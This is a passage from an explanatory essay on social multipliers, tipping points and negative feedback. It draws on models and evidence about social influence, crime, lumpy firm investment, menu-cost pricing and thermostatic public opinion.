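where the density is the share of people whose switching points lie within one unit of the current level. The approximation works as long as the density stays about the same over the range that the push covers. It fails where many people share a switching point. If 300,000 of the commuters had all settled on £2, the penny that took the price past £2 would move all of them together.

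### Adding social influence

Commuters may also care what other commuters do. The economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf published a model of such choices in 2001. In a simple version, a person adopts a behaviour if three terms add up to more than zero. The first is the person's private inclination for or against the behaviour, which varies across the population with a spread of s. The second is a push, h, that is the same for everyone. The third is social influence, J(a − ½), where a is the share of people who have adopted, so it encourages adoption when a is above half and discourages it when a is below half. Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) uses a similar division, into intrinsic values, material payoffs and social interactions, to survey research on changing norms in developing countries.

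If the private inclinations follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one, the share of adopters settles where

a = L((h + J(a − ½)) / s), with L(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

This is Granovetter's threshold model of crowd behavior in another form. A person's threshold is the value of *a* at which the sum reaches zero, and the right-hand side is the share of people whose thresholds are at or below *a*.

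The feedback gain is the density of people on the verge of switching multiplied by the strength of social influence (J), or J·a(1 − a)/s. It peaks at J/(4s), when half the population has adopted. At 10 per cent adoption it is only about a third as large, because few people are close to switching.

With a gain of g, the successive rounds of adoption add up to the direct effect of the push multiplied by 1/(1 − g), the social multiplier. The table shows a population that starts at 50 per cent adoption with a spread of 1. Its last two columns are exact solutions of the equation.

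| Social influence (J) | Gain at 50% | Social multiplier | Adoption after a push of 0.1 | Adoption after a push of 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 52.5% | 55.0% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 55.0% | 59.7% |
| 3.6 | 0.9 | 10 | 67.4% | 75.1% |

With a gain of 0.5, social influence doubles the effect of the push, and doubling the push still almost exactly doubles the effect. With a gain of 0.9, the formula predicts a rise of 25 points from the smaller push, but the true rise is 17.4. The gain drops as adoption moves away from 50 per cent, to about 0.79 at the new level, so the later rounds bring in fewer people than the formula assumes. Doubling the push then increases the rise by less than half. This population has only one stable state and drifts back to 50 per cent if the push ends, although a newspaper might well call the jump from 50 to 67 per cent a tipping point.

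### When the population does tip

If J is 5 and the spread is still 1, the gain at 50 per cent is 1.25. The population can no longer rest there, and it settles at either 14.5 or 85.5 per cent. Starting from the lower state, increasingly large pushes have these effects:

| Push | Adoption | Gain at that level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 14.5% | 0.62 |
| 0.05 | 16.3% | 0.68 |
| 0.10 | 19.0% | 0.77 |
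| 0.15 | 24.6% | 0.93 |
| 0.16 | 89.4% | 0.48 |

The lower state disappears when the push reaches about 0.156. A push slightly below that size converts about one person in ten, and one slightly above it converts three-quarters of the population. If the push then ends, adoption falls back only to 85.5 per cent. This is a tipping point in the full sense, but in most of the table the population responds modestly to pushes. A push of 0.1, almost two-thirds of the critical size, raises adoption by 4.5 points.

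The gain is below 1 in every row because a population would not stay settled in a state with a larger gain. Any settled population therefore responds roughly in proportion to a small enough push, even if it can tip. In practice, it matters how close the population is to tipping. The gain gives some warning of this in the model, where the social multiplier climbs from 2.6 to about 14 as the push grows from 0 to 0.15.

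If people differ more, so that the spread s widens from 1 to 2.5 while J stays at 5, the gain at 50 per cent falls from 1.25 to 0.5, and the two stable states merge into a single one at 50 per cent. A push of 0.1 then moves adoption to 52 per cent, and a push of 0.2 moves it to 54. People still respond to each other as strongly as before, but fewer are on the verge of following each new adopter. Tipping requires J to be more than four times s, so showing that a society can tip requires evidence of how much people differ as well as evidence that they conform.

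Efferson, Vogt and Fehr, in *The promise and the peril of using social influence* (2020), reached the same conclusion about female genital cutting. Campaigners often hope that if they persuade enough families to stop, the rest will follow, because parents want their daughters to be able to marry. If all families attach the same value to cutting, they share one tipping point, and past it every remaining family stops. But some families worry about the health risks and others believe that cutting makes girls morally upright, so they differ in how many others must stop before they do. Depending on how these thresholds are distributed, there may be no tipping point, even though every family in the model would follow a large enough majority.

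### Measured multipliers

Glaeser, Sacerdote and Scheinkman (1996), in *Crime and Social Interactions*, tried to measure the size of social multipliers by looking at how much crime rates vary between cities. If each resident of a city of 100,000 decided independently, with a 5 per cent chance of committing a crime, about 19 in 20 such cities would have rates between 4.86 and 5.14 per cent. Actual rates in 1985 ranged from 8 serious crimes per 1,000 residents in Ridgewood Village, New Jersey, to 384 in nearby Atlantic City, though tourists inflate the second figure. Measurable local conditions generally explained less than 30 per cent of the variation between cities.

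Their model arranges people in a line. Some are "fixed", meaning that they obey or break the law whatever others do, and the rest copy the person before them. If the fixed share is π, crime rates vary more between cities than they would with independent decisions by a factor of

(2 − π)/π.

If everybody is fixed, meaning unaffected by what others do, imitation multiplies the variance in crime rates between cities by a factor of 1. If one person in ten is fixed, the factor is 19, because each fixed person sets the behaviour of a long run of followers. Glaeser and colleagues used the actual variation, after allowing for differences between cities, to estimate that social interaction was high for larceny and car theft, moderate for assault, burglary and robbery, and very low for murder and rape. They also applied the method to deaths from cancer and diabetes, where little imitation is possible,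 and found almost none.

If cities tipped between high-crime and low-crime states, such data would show their crime rates bunched around a few typical values. Glaeser and colleagues found no such bunching. Even when they allowed for up to seven groups of cities, most of the excess variation remained. They concluded that models with several stable states could not explain the differences on their own, and they preferred one in which influence is local and some people ignore it. Their evidence therefore points to strong imitation without citywide tipping, at least for minor crimes.

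A later paper, *The Social Multiplier* (Glaeser, Sacerdote and Scheinkman, 2002), measured multipliers more directly by comparing the effect of a characteristic on individuals with its effect on whole groups. If people influence one another, the group effect should be larger because it includes the knock-on effects. The cleanest test used students at Dartmouth College, which assigns roommates more or less at random. Students who had drunk beer in high school were 10.4 percentage points more likely to join a fraternity or sorority. The association between beer drinking and membership was 1.4 times as large across floors of about eight students and 2.2 times as large across dormitories of about 28. These multipliers correspond to gains of about 0.3 and 0.56. (The paper prints 0.38 for floors, but its formula gives 0.30.) Grades showed no multiplier.

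The dormitory figure is weak evidence. It comes from 57 dormitories, and its standard error is more than 80 per cent of the estimate, so the data are consistent with no multiplier. The other characteristics that predicted membership, such as family income, did not have larger effects in larger groups.

For crime, Glaeser and colleagues predicted crime rates from the population's ages, since young people commit more crimes, and then checked how much more actual rates varied than predicted ones. The multiplier was 1.7 for counties, 2.8 for states and 8.2 for the whole country over time. For homicide alone the national figure was 4.5, which fits poorly with the 1996 finding that murder involves almost no social interaction. Both results could be true if influence worked nationally, for example through the news, and moved every city together. More likely, something other than imitation, such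 as the crack epidemic, changed at the same time as the age structure. Glaeser and colleagues say they do not necessarily believe in the amount of interaction these estimates imply.

They also estimated multipliers of 1.7 for local areas and 2.2 for states for the effect of education and other characteristics on wages. A worker may earn more because the neighbours are well educated, but the higher wages do not make the neighbours better educated. Without that feedback, the multiplier is 1 + g rather than 1/(1 − g), so this kind of influence can enlarge an effect but cannot make it grow without limit.

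Apart from the national crime figures, these estimates suggest that social influence commonly multiplies effects by between 1 and 3, which would mean gains of up to about two-thirds. Goel and colleagues' results for online sharing and the 11 per cent multiplier for drug marketing imply even lower gains. However, the method could not have produced a gain above 1, because it assumes a linear model that has settled, in which every finite multiplier above 1 corresponds to a gain below 1. The estimates describe how societies respond near their current state, and they provide little evidence of how far away a tipping point might be.

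Bisin, Moro and Topa, in *The Empirical Content of Models with Multiple Equilibria* (2011), studied teenage smoking with a method that does allow for several possible outcomes. They found strong influence both across whole schools and among friends, and their estimated model often had more than one equilibrium. This is the best evidence here against the view that gains are always well below 1. However, it depends on separating influence from the tendency of teenagers who like smoking to become friends, which is the hardest problem in this research.

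### The reflection problem

The economist Charles Manski named that difficulty the reflection problem. In his 2006 lecture *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, he compared it to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same moment. Someone who knew nothing about optics could not tell whether the image caused the person's movements, the person caused the image's, or both responded to something else. Similarly, members of a group may behave alike because they influence one another or because they have similar characteristics and live in similar circumstances.

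Researchers knew that shared circumstances could mislead them. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, showed that the problem remains even without hidden circumstances. Suppose that a school's dropout rate is 2 points higher for every 10 points more poverty among its pupils. Perhaps poverty itself adds 2 points and pupils ignore each other, or perhaps poverty adds 1 point and pupils' influence on each other, with a gain of 0.5, doubles it. If measured poverty differs only between schools and not between pupils within a school, both accounts fit the data perfectly, however many schools there are. A group's average behaviour reflects the characteristics of its members, so it adds no new information.

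If every school has the same mix of pupils, average behaviour does not differ between schools, so researchers cannot learn its effect. Manski showed that the data can reveal this effect only when the characteristics that define groups are moderately related to those that affect behaviour. Even then, researchers must know beforehand whose behaviour people respond to, because they cannot test a guess about the groups with the same data. Manski takes no position on whether social influence is strong, but suggests that these limits explain why economists and sociologists could hold opposite views on it for decades without either side having to give way.

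The difference matters for policy as well as theory, because a programme that persuades some pupils to stay in school will lead others to stay only if pupils influence one another.

Glaeser and colleagues showed that the multiplier usually looks too large when everyone in an area shares an unmeasured advantage. It looks too small when similar people merely live near one another, because the estimate for individuals already includes some of their neighbours' influence. Since Manski's work, researchers have relied more on natural experiments in which chance decides who people's peers are. Small groups chosen by chance still differ a little, which made the Dartmouth comparison possible. Even so, Blume, Brock and colleagues judged in a survey of these methods that a mature "social econometrics" had yet to emerge.

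### Bunched thresholds

The smooth result depends on people's thresholds being widely spread. A legal deadline, a round-number price or a shared belief about when a protest becomes safe can give many people nearly the same threshold. In the model, this means the spread s is small, and when J is 2, an s below 0.5 is enough to produce two stable states.

People who follow the same rule can still have different thresholds for the population as a whole, because their social surroundings differ. Wiedermann and colleagues simulated a network of 100,000 people with about ten contacts each, all of whom would act once the same share of their contacts did. Measured against the whole population, their thresholds varied widely, because some people happened to have many contacts who had already acted and others had none. A person with a high threshold may therefore be on the edge of the network rather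 than stubborn.

But this spread did not make the change smooth. Wiedermann and colleagues divided people into those certain to act, those who might and those who never would. When few people might act, the final number who did rose gradually as the certain group grew, but when more than about half might, it jumped once the certain group reached somewhere between 15 and 22 per cent of the population. Variety in people's thresholds makes tipping less likely but does not rule it out, and its effect depends on where the thresholds lie as well as how widely they vary.

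### Friends who resemble each other

People mostly respond to those around them, who tend to be like them, so the relevant spread may be much smaller than the whole population's. With J at 3, a population with a spread of 1 has a gain of 0.75 at 50 per cent and cannot tip, but a like-minded group within it with a spread of 0.6 has a gain of 1.25 and can. Watts and Dodds likewise found that close-knit groups could sustain a cascade in networks where scattered individuals could not.

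If a thousand groups each tip at a different level of pressure, the society as a whole still changes smoothly, for the same reason the commuters' total did. The whole society tips only if tipping in some groups triggers it in others.

Efferson and colleagues simulated both effects of clustering, in which like-minded families associate mainly with one another. Clustering can let the abandonment of cutting take hold in one part of the population without being common everywhere, but abandonment then spreads less easily to the other parts. For campaigns that reached a tenth of families, chosen at random or from those most open to change, some clustering was better than none, and weak clustering was usually best. Larger campaigns mostly did worse as clustering increased. Choosing families at random was generally the most reliable way to spread abandonment to families the campaign had not approached,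 because it put a few converts in every part of the population.

### When variety helps

A wider spread also supplies people willing to go first. In the example with J at 5, the population with a spread of 1 could be stuck at 14.5 per cent adoption, and widening the spread to 2.5 took it to 50 per cent without any push. The effect was sharper in Granovetter's crowd with bell-shaped thresholds, where the spread widened only slightly. Sceptics therefore can't assume that heterogeneity will keep effects small. It reduces the gain among people in the middle, but it can also start adoption in a population where nobody would otherwise move.

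Which effect is stronger depends on the shape of the distribution. In the simulations by Efferson and colleagues, the families' attitudes before the campaign mattered far more than anything the campaigners did. If most families were already fairly open to stopping, the change spread widely whether the campaign was large or small. If most were resistant, it hardly spread at all. The campaigners' choices made much difference only when attitudes were balanced between the two.

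Campaigners often start with the most receptive families, which Efferson and colleagues consider probably the worst choice for setting off further change. These families might have followed others anyway, and converting them leaves only the harder cases for social influence to persuade. Starting with the most resistant families would work better in theory. But in a field experiment in 122 Sudanese communities, the people most in favour of cutting were the least likely to respond, and adding this to the simulations removed most of the advantage of starting with them.

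Efferson and colleagues also suggest a way to judge in advance whether a push could tip a community. If cutting is nearly universal, the community may be in one of two stable states, and a push might tip it into the other, although families there may also simply prefer the practice. If cutting and non-cutting families live side by side, social influence has probably had plenty of time to move the community one way or the other and has not done so. Surveys of attitudes and practices often find this mix.

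## Lumpy decisions by firms and the size of shocks

Firms make many of their changes in large, infrequent steps. A manufacturer may run the same machines for years and then replace the whole line, and a shop may leave a price alone for months and then raise it by a tenth. Tax returns, factory censuses and price records show the individual decisions, and national statistics show the totals. Economists can therefore measure whether the totals jump when individual firms make large changes, which is mostly guesswork for riots and fashions.

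### Long waits and large outlays

Economists call investment lumpy when a firm spends little for a long time and then makes a large outlay. *Lumpy Investment, Business Cycles, and Stimulus Policy* (Winberry 2016, final version 2021) used American corporate tax returns for 1998 to 2010. In 23.7 per cent of the yearly records, the firm invested less than 1 per cent of the value of its capital, and in 14.4 per cent it invested more than 20 per cent. An earlier study of factories found that a single project could account for up to 40 per cent of an average plant's investment over 16 years. Only about 8 per cent of manufacturing plants make no investment in an average year, but around a fifth make an unusually large change.

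The usual explanation for lumpy investment is a fixed cost. Shutting down a production line costs much the same whether the firm replaces one machine or ten, so the firm waits until its capital is far from the level it wants, then closes the whole gap at once. The larger the gap, the more likely the firm is to act. Machines wear out and firms grow, so at any time many firms have less capital than they want, but the shortfall is still too small to justify the cost. Good news about the economy raises the desired level for all of them together. If the rise is large enough, firms that would have invested at different times over several years all invest now.

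### What happens when wages and interest rates respond

In *Idiosyncratic Shocks and the Role of Nonconvexities in Plant and Aggregate Investment* (2007; published in *Econometrica* in 2008), Khan and Thomas built a model economy that reproduces the pattern among American plants. They then simulated a large rise in productivity, of two standard deviations, and an equal fall, once with wages and interest rates fixed and once with both free to move.

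| Change, in percentage points | Wages and interest rates fixed | Wages and interest rates free to move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of plants making large adjustments, after the rise | +59 | +3.6 |
| Investment as a share of capital, after the rise | +59 | +2.9 |
| Investment as a share of capital, after the fall | −20.3 | −2.6 |

With wages and interest rates fixed, the model economy behaves much as tipping-point theorists would expect. Plants rush to invest together, and the response to good news is nearly three times the response to bad news. When wages and interest rates can move, both effects almost disappear. If every plant invested at once, households would have to cut consumption sharply to pay for it, which they would do only for a higher return. Interest rates therefore rise, and so do wages. The average plant then wants about 5 per cent more capital instead of 43 per cent more,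 and few plants find that worth the fixed cost. The totals are almost the same as in a version of the model with no fixed costs.

This is negative feedback, in which a change sets off forces that oppose it, and in the model it is strong enough to hide the lumps completely. Khan and Thomas also point out that American investment shows little sign of the sudden surges that the fixed-price version produces.

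### A dispute about one number

The result depends on how much firms cut investment when interest rates rise. *Aggregation in Heterogeneous-Firm Models* (Koby and Wolf, 2020) reports that, if nothing else changes, a rise of one percentage point in the interest rate reduces investment by almost 500 per cent in the Khan and Thomas model and by about 7 per cent in Winberry's model.

Suppose investment would rise by 10 percentage points more in a boom than in a recession in response to the same good news. If the sensitivity of investment to the interest rate is 500, a change of 0.02 percentage points in the rate would cancel the difference. If the sensitivity is 7, the rate would have to change by about 1.4 points, which would have other effects, such as encouraging households to save more.

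To find out which figure is realistic, Koby and Wolf studied American tax changes in 2001–04 and 2008–10 that let firms deduct the cost of investments sooner, which works like a temporary cut in the cost of capital. They compared how firms responded and estimated a sensitivity of about 5 per cent. Such comparisons leave out anything that affects all firms alike, including changes in the national interest rate. This is normally a weakness, but it helps here because the disputed figure describes what firms do before interest rates respond.

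Winberry questions the other half of the mechanism. In the standard model of business cycles, inflation-adjusted interest rates move almost in step with output, with a correlation of 0.97. In American data since 1947 the correlation is slightly negative, about −0.17 for Treasury bills and −0.4 for corporate bonds. If borrowing doesn't become more expensive in booms, higher rates can't hold investment back. In a model that matches these data, investment responds up to 35 per cent more to a shock in a strong boom than in an equally deep recession, because more firms are close to investing when the shock arrives.

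Bachmann, Caballero and Engel (2013), in *Aggregate Implications of Lumpy Investment*, used quarterly American data from 1960 to 2005 to test whether investment responds more to shocks after periods of high investment. The errors of their forecasting equation were larger after such periods. If the shocks were about the same size throughout, investment responded about 50 per cent more at the peak in 2000 than at the trough in 1961. Larger shocks in booms could also explain the errors, but Bachmann and colleagues found no such pattern in productivity or total output.

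Bachmann and colleagues also noticed a problem with the Khan and Thomas model at the level of single industries. One industry's success has little effect on the national interest rate, so the rate does little to restrain that industry's investment. By their calculation, the model makes investment in a narrowly defined industry about 27 times as volatile as it really is. This is probably the strongest evidence against the view that interest rates and wages do all the smoothing. They attribute the smoothing about equally to fixed costs and price movements. Khan and Thomas had already examined a 2006 draft of this work and traced its main result to the assumptions that households hardly mind swings in their consumption and that firms must replace half of the capital that wears out. The published model still needs required maintenance to match the pattern in the data fully, but it accounts for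 more than 60 per cent of the pattern without it.

The sensitivity also depends on how much firms differ. *A Note on nonconvex adjustment costs in lumpy investment models* (Fang, 2022) starts with a model in which the fixed cost varies between firms and over time, and the sensitivity is about 5 per cent. Removing that variation while keeping the average cost the same raises the sensitivity to about 600 per cent, nearly all of it from firms switching together between doing nothing and investing heavily. Without the variation, firms' thresholds are bunched, as in the previous section.

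Even the critics' estimates are modest compared with the usual claims about tipping points. An investment response that is 35 to 50 per cent larger in a boom would matter a great deal to a finance ministry planning a tax cut, but investment does not grow uncontrollably in either case.

### The cost of changing a price

A menu cost is a fixed cost of changing a price. The name comes from restaurants that have to print new menus, but it also covers the time a manager spends deciding on a price. A firm with such a cost puts up with a slightly wrong price and corrects it only when the gap between the actual and ideal price becomes expensive.

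Central banks have mostly used a simpler model, published by Guillermo Calvo in 1983, in which firms get chances to change their prices at random times. Individual firms clearly don't behave this way. But Auclert, Rigato and colleagues showed in *New Pricing Models, Same Old Phillips Curves?* (2022) that, for shocks that are not too large, inflation in a wide class of menu-cost models follows almost the same path as in a random-repricing model.

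Their proof separates two effects of a rise in costs. Some firms that would have waited now reprice, and firms that were going to reprice anyway choose a slightly higher price. Each effect alone is the same as in a model where the chance of repricing depends only on the time since the last change. Together they come very close to a model where that chance is constant. Fixed costs usually make prices rise faster than in a model with the same number of price changes made at random, because the firms that reprice tend to be those whose prices are furthest from ideal. But a cost increase twice as large still has about twice the effect. Auclert and colleagues found only limited departures from this proportionality for shocks that produce inflation of up to 5 per cent, and more flexible prices for larger shocks.

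### The energy shock of 2022

The rise in energy prices in 2022 was well outside that range. Cavallo, Lippi and Miyahara (2023), in *Large Shocks Travel Fast*, collected daily food and drink prices from retailers' websites in six European countries and the United States. Leaving out temporary sales, the average product changed price 1.9 times a year in 2019–21 and 4.3 times a year in 2022–23. In the earlier period, the frequency ranged from 0.8 in Britain and 1.2 in Germany to 2.1 in the United States and 2.3 in the Netherlands. French manufacturers and service firms also changed prices more than twice as often as before.

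A random-repricing model cannot produce this increase in how often firms change prices, because it fixes the frequency in advance. Cavallo and colleagues fitted a different model to the years before 2022, in which firms are more likely to reprice when their prices are further from ideal. When they gave it a large cost shock, firms repriced about as often as in the data, and costs passed into prices much faster than usual. The simulated prices adjusted faster than real ones, perhaps because real firms hesitate to move before their competitors. Simulated prices also responded more slowly to a large fall in costs than to a large rise, since a price that is too low loses a firm more money than one that is too high by the same percentage.

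### Small gaps and large gaps

The most direct evidence comes from Belgium, where researchers had data on firms' costs as well as their prices. In *Micro and Macro Cost-Price Dynamics in Normal Times and During Inflation Surges*, Gagliardone, Gertler and colleagues (2026) estimated how far each firm's price was from its ideal price. Their records ran from 1999 to 2023 and covered 80 to 90 per cent of domestic manufacturing. When the gap was small, the chance of repricing hardly varied, and the average price change was proportional to the gap. When the gap exceeded 20 per cent, firms repriced more often, and each further point of gap had about twice as much effect. A model with a fixed repricing frequency accounted well for inflation before the pandemic but for only about two-thirds of the surge afterwards.

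They also found that the chance of repricing rises roughly with the square of the gap, which allows a simple calculation. Suppose that a firm whose ideal price differs from its current price by x reprices this quarter with probability a + bx², and closes the whole gap if it does. The gaps are spread evenly around zero with standard deviation s. If a shock then raises every firm's ideal price by d, the average price rise in the quarter is

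(a + 3bs²)·d + b·d³.

The first part is proportional to the shock, and the second part is negligible when the shock is small. In a made-up example, a is 0.3 and b is 5. Before the shock, half the firms want prices 10 per cent higher and half want them 10 per cent lower, so the average price is steady.

| Rise in ideal prices | Firms repricing this quarter | Average price rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
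| 0% | 35.0% | 0% |
| 1% | 35.1% | 0.45% |
| 2% | 35.2% | 0.90% |
| 10% | 40.0% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 55.0% | 13.0% |

Raising the shock from 1 to 2 per cent doubles the effect, while raising it from 10 to 20 per cent multiplies it by 2.6. What counts as a small shock depends on s, the spread of firms' existing gaps, because where firms already differ a lot, it takes a larger shock to substantially change the number that act.

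Inflation can also feed on itself. When prices are rising fast, an old price becomes wrong sooner, so firms reprice more often, which raises inflation further. *The Inflation Accelerator* (Blanco, Boar and colleagues, 2024) estimates the strength of this loop with a model fitted to American data. The slope of the Phillips curve, which relates inflation to economic activity, was 0.02 in the 1990s and 0.12 in the high-inflation 1970s and 1980s. Without the loop, it would have reached only 0.04. This positive feedback is therefore weak in ordinary times and strong after large shocks, but it does not make inflation grow without limit.

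How well menu costs explain the extra repricing is less certain. *Nonlinear Dynamics in Menu Cost Economies* (Blanco, Boar and colleagues, 2024) finds that the standard models that match the varied sizes of real price changes predict a nearly constant share of prices changing, but the actual share rises when inflation is high. That rise is a measurement and doesn't depend on any of these models.

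### From firms to other populations

The same population of firms can respond proportionally to small shocks and more than proportionally to large ones. A proportional response in calm years is therefore poor evidence of what a large shock would do, and the surge after 2022 is poor evidence that small cost increases have outsized effects. Small shocks in the same direction can also accumulate if they arrive faster than firms adjust to them. Bachmann and colleagues found that investment responds more to the next shock the longer an expansion has lasted.

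Part of this result depends on markets. When many firms want to invest at once, borrowing or labour may become more expensive and discourage some of them. Nothing similar happens when many families give up a custom at once, and it may even become easier for the next family to do the same. The finding about small shocks to prices doesn't depend on rising costs, because it follows from firms being at different distances from their next price change. Even when wages and interest rates are fixed in the Khan and Thomas model, a small shock only slightly changes the number of plants investing.

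Prices also differ from customs in that a firm's ideal price depends largely on its own costs. If costs rise permanently by 10 per cent, prices in these models eventually rise by about 10 per cent, and the size of the shock mainly affects how quickly they get there. Fixed costs speed up or slow down the change without creating a second stable state. In a protest or a fashion, what each person wants may depend mostly on what others do, in which case the strength of social influence matters as much as the size of the shock.

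## Public opinion and politics that push back

Politics has no equivalent of the rising wages and interest rates that can restrain investment, but it does have other forms of negative feedback. Voters may want less of a policy once the government has supplied more of it, and opponents may organise to reverse it. The voters' reaction usually stabilises politics, but organised opposition can destabilise it because one campaign often provokes another.

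### The public as a thermostat

Thermostatic opinion is the tendency of public demand for a policy to fall as the government supplies more of it, and to rise as the government supplies less. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, expressed the idea as

R = P* − P,

where P is the actual level of a policy and P* is the level that the public prefers, meaning the preference of the person in the middle of the range. R is the relative preference, or how much more of the policy the public wants than it has. Pollsters usually measure R, because they ask whether the government spends too much or too little and almost never ask how much it should spend.

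Suppose the public wants £100 billion spent on a programme and gets it. A new government then raises spending to £110 billion without persuading anyone that the programme deserves more. Each year after that, politicians respond to public opinion by closing half the gap between actual and preferred spending.

| Year | Preferred spending | Actual spending | Relative preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
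| Before the push | £100bn | £100bn | 0 |
| 1 | £100bn | £110bn | −£10bn |
| 2 | £100bn | £105bn | −£5bn |
| 3 | £100bn | £102.5bn | −£2.5bn |

By the third year, only a quarter of the increase is left. If an event such as a war had instead raised preferred spending to £110 billion, actual spending would climb towards that level and stay there, and demand for more would fade because people had got what they wanted. A fall in the share of people who want more of a policy therefore does not necessarily indicate hostility to it.

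### Evidence from budgets

Wlezien tested the model on American surveys and budgets from 1977 to 1991, measuring relative preference by net support, the percentage of people who said the government spent too little minus the percentage who said it spent too much. For each 1 per cent rise, after inflation, in the defence money that Congress approved, net support for more defence spending fell by 2.7 points. The estimate controls for changes in how many Americans disliked the Soviet Union, and it hardly changed when Wlezien left out 1981 and 1982, the years of the largest increases. But it rests on only 15 annual observations.

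The public responded much less to social spending. A 1 per cent rise in the total for cities, education, the environment, health and welfare lowered net support by about 0.18 points. When Wlezien looked at each programme's own budget, he found a statistically significant response only for welfare. The model also worked poorly for crime, foreign aid and space exploration.

In *What moves (spending) mood?*, Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin (2025) studied preferences from 1973 to 2019 and confirmed that the response is less specific than the equation suggests. People mostly reacted to total social spending, not to spending on the programme named in the survey question. An extra $100 billion in total social spending, at 2012 prices, lowered net support for a typical programme by about 2.4 points in the same year. Opinion on education barely responded to anything. The public also wanted more social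 spending as the economy grew, so its preferred level rose a great deal over the period. The effects of social spending and the size of the economy are hard to separate because the two rose almost together, with a correlation of 0.95. The researchers acknowledge that each effect appears only when the analysis includes both.

In *Degrees of Democracy* (2010), Soroka and Wlezien found thermostatic opinion in the United States, Britain and Canada, though its strength varied. In *Dynamics of public opinion and policy response under proportional and plurality elections* (2022), McGann, Dellepiane-Avellaneda and Bartle measured how opinion responded to policy and how policy responded to opinion in Britain and the Netherlands. They combined many survey questions into a single scale, measured in standard deviations, of how much people wanted taxes and spending to rise.

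| | Britain | Netherlands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift in opinion against spending when spending rises by 1% of GDP | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Yearly change in spending when opinion stays one standard deviation from neutral | 0.44% of GDP | 0.96% of GDP |

Multiplying the two rows gives the strength of the whole loop. In Britain, public opinion would reverse about 10 per cent of an increase in spending each year, leaving half of it after six or seven years. In the Netherlands, it would reverse about 8 per cent a year. These products combine two uncertain estimates, but they suggest that thermostatic opinion reverses a change over many years rather than stopping it quickly.

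### How people notice

The public can respond thermostatically only to policy changes it notices, and most people pay little attention to government budgets. In Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), an interview with Soroka and Wlezien, the two researchers say people seem to learn about spending from the news. They counted sentences about spending going up or down in coverage since 1980 from 17 newspapers and six television stations, then subtracted the decreases from the increases. The coverage followed actual spending on defence, welfare and health fairly well, and opinion followed the coverage. This was not true of education or the environment. The public responded to coverage that built up over several years, not just to the latest news. A change too slight or gradual for anyone to report, as a small bias in the answers of AI systems might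 be, would probably provoke little thermostatic response.

Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues, in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* (2021), argue that most people need to know even less. Voters know which party holds the White House and that Democrats generally favour more government than Republicans, so they can infer which way policy is moving. Their example is Barack Obama's health reform. Its requirement that individuals buy insurance came from a conservative think tank, and the plan resembled one a Republican governor had introduced in Massachusetts. The public still saw it as decisively liberal, because a Democratic president championed it and nearly all the votes for it came from Democrats.

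In an earlier paper, *Beyond the Thermostat*, the same four researchers (Coggins, Stimson and colleagues) tested this idea by measuring how opinion on each issue moved from year to year relative to the president's party. Opinion moved away from the president's side on 20 of 21 issues that consistently divide the parties, and about half of these movements were statistically significant. Opinion on taxation moved by 0.69 points a year, or about 5.5 points over a two-term presidency. Ten issues on which the parties usually agree, such as space exploration and Social Security (the state pension), showed no significant movement of this kind. The researchers sorted the issues into the two groups themselves and acknowledge that their choices were partly subjective.

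People apparently respond both to the president's party and to what the government does. When Van Hauwaert and colleagues added the president's party to their analysis, net support for social spending was about three points lower under Democratic presidents, but the estimated effect of spending shrank by only about a seventh.

Thermostatic opinion can also make polls jump without anyone's underlying preferences changing. In a simplified model by Coggins and colleagues, a third of voters want more government than either party offers, and a third want less than either offers. The remaining third are in between, so they want less government under Democrats and more under Republicans. When a Republican president replaces a Democrat, the share asking for more government doubles from 33 to 67 per cent. This would look like a cascade in a newspaper chart, even though no voter in the model has influenced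 another.

American support for trade rose sharply in 2025. According to Good Authority's *On trade, public opinion is already moving away from Trump* (2025), about 60 per cent of Americans had a favourable view of trade in 2024. In early February 2025, just after President Trump announced tariffs on Mexico, Canada and China, Gallup found that 81 per cent saw trade as an opportunity for economic growth rather than a threat. Opinion had also become more favourable during Trump's first term.

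This partly fits the thermostatic account. Another survey found that liberals' views shifted most, and that the shift began before Trump took office, so they cannot have been reacting to the tariffs alone. Support also rose among Republicans in the Gallup poll, perhaps because they expected trade to go better under Trump, which would reflect approval of the president rather than resistance.

### Opinions that keep moving the same way

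When opinion is thermostatic, gains for a social movement tend to produce demands for less. Coggins and colleagues found that opinion on equality for black Americans, women and gay people did not follow this pattern. The table shows how far opinion moved in a liberal direction on average.

| Issue | Period | Points a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Racial equality | 1947–2010 | 0.35 |
| Women's equality | 1973–2008 | 0.44 |
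| Gay equality | 1978–2010 | 0.68 |

Support for gay equality rose from the low 40s in the 1970s to the mid-60s by 2010 on their scale, whichever party held the presidency. Policy moved in the same direction over the long run without producing a lasting reaction. Racial attitudes showed some thermostatic movement, but the long-term trend outweighed it.

These trends arose because younger generations replaced older, less liberal ones and because people of every generation changed their views. In American surveys that asked people to rate their warmth towards gays and lesbians from 0 to 100, the average was about 25 for the oldest group and 56 for the youngest. Within each generation, the average rose by about 0.8 points a year.

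Atkinson and colleagues call these issues cultural shifts and attribute them largely to social movements and changing norms. Positive feedback may have contributed, for example if growing acceptance led more gay people to come out, which made their colleagues more accepting. But a steady rise over three decades fits a tipping point poorly. These trends are better evidence against the assumption that public opinion always pushes back, because the preferred level in Wlezien's equation kept moving.

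### The search for mass backlash

Backlash is a stronger claim than thermostatic opinion. Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2015), in *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes*, define it as a large, negative and lasting shift in opinion against a policy or group after an event that threatens the status quo. Under thermostatic opinion, people who wanted a little more of something stop asking for it, whereas in a backlash people turn against something they had tolerated or become more hostile to it than before.

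Bishin and colleagues looked for backlash by randomly assigning people to read one of four fictitious news stories. In two of them, a court or a legislature extended gay rights in Oregon. The third was about a gay pride parade, and the fourth, for comparison, was about gun control. The researchers then asked how warmly people felt towards gays and lesbians, whether they supported same-sex marriage and how much the issue mattered to them.

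The second test used a real event. According to the University of California, Irvine (UCI), the team surveyed more than 2,400 people in early June 2013. Later that month the Supreme Court made two widely publicised rulings in favour of gay rights, and in the following days the researchers gave the comparison story to a new sample. They found no backlash in either test, even among groups that tended to dislike gays and lesbians.

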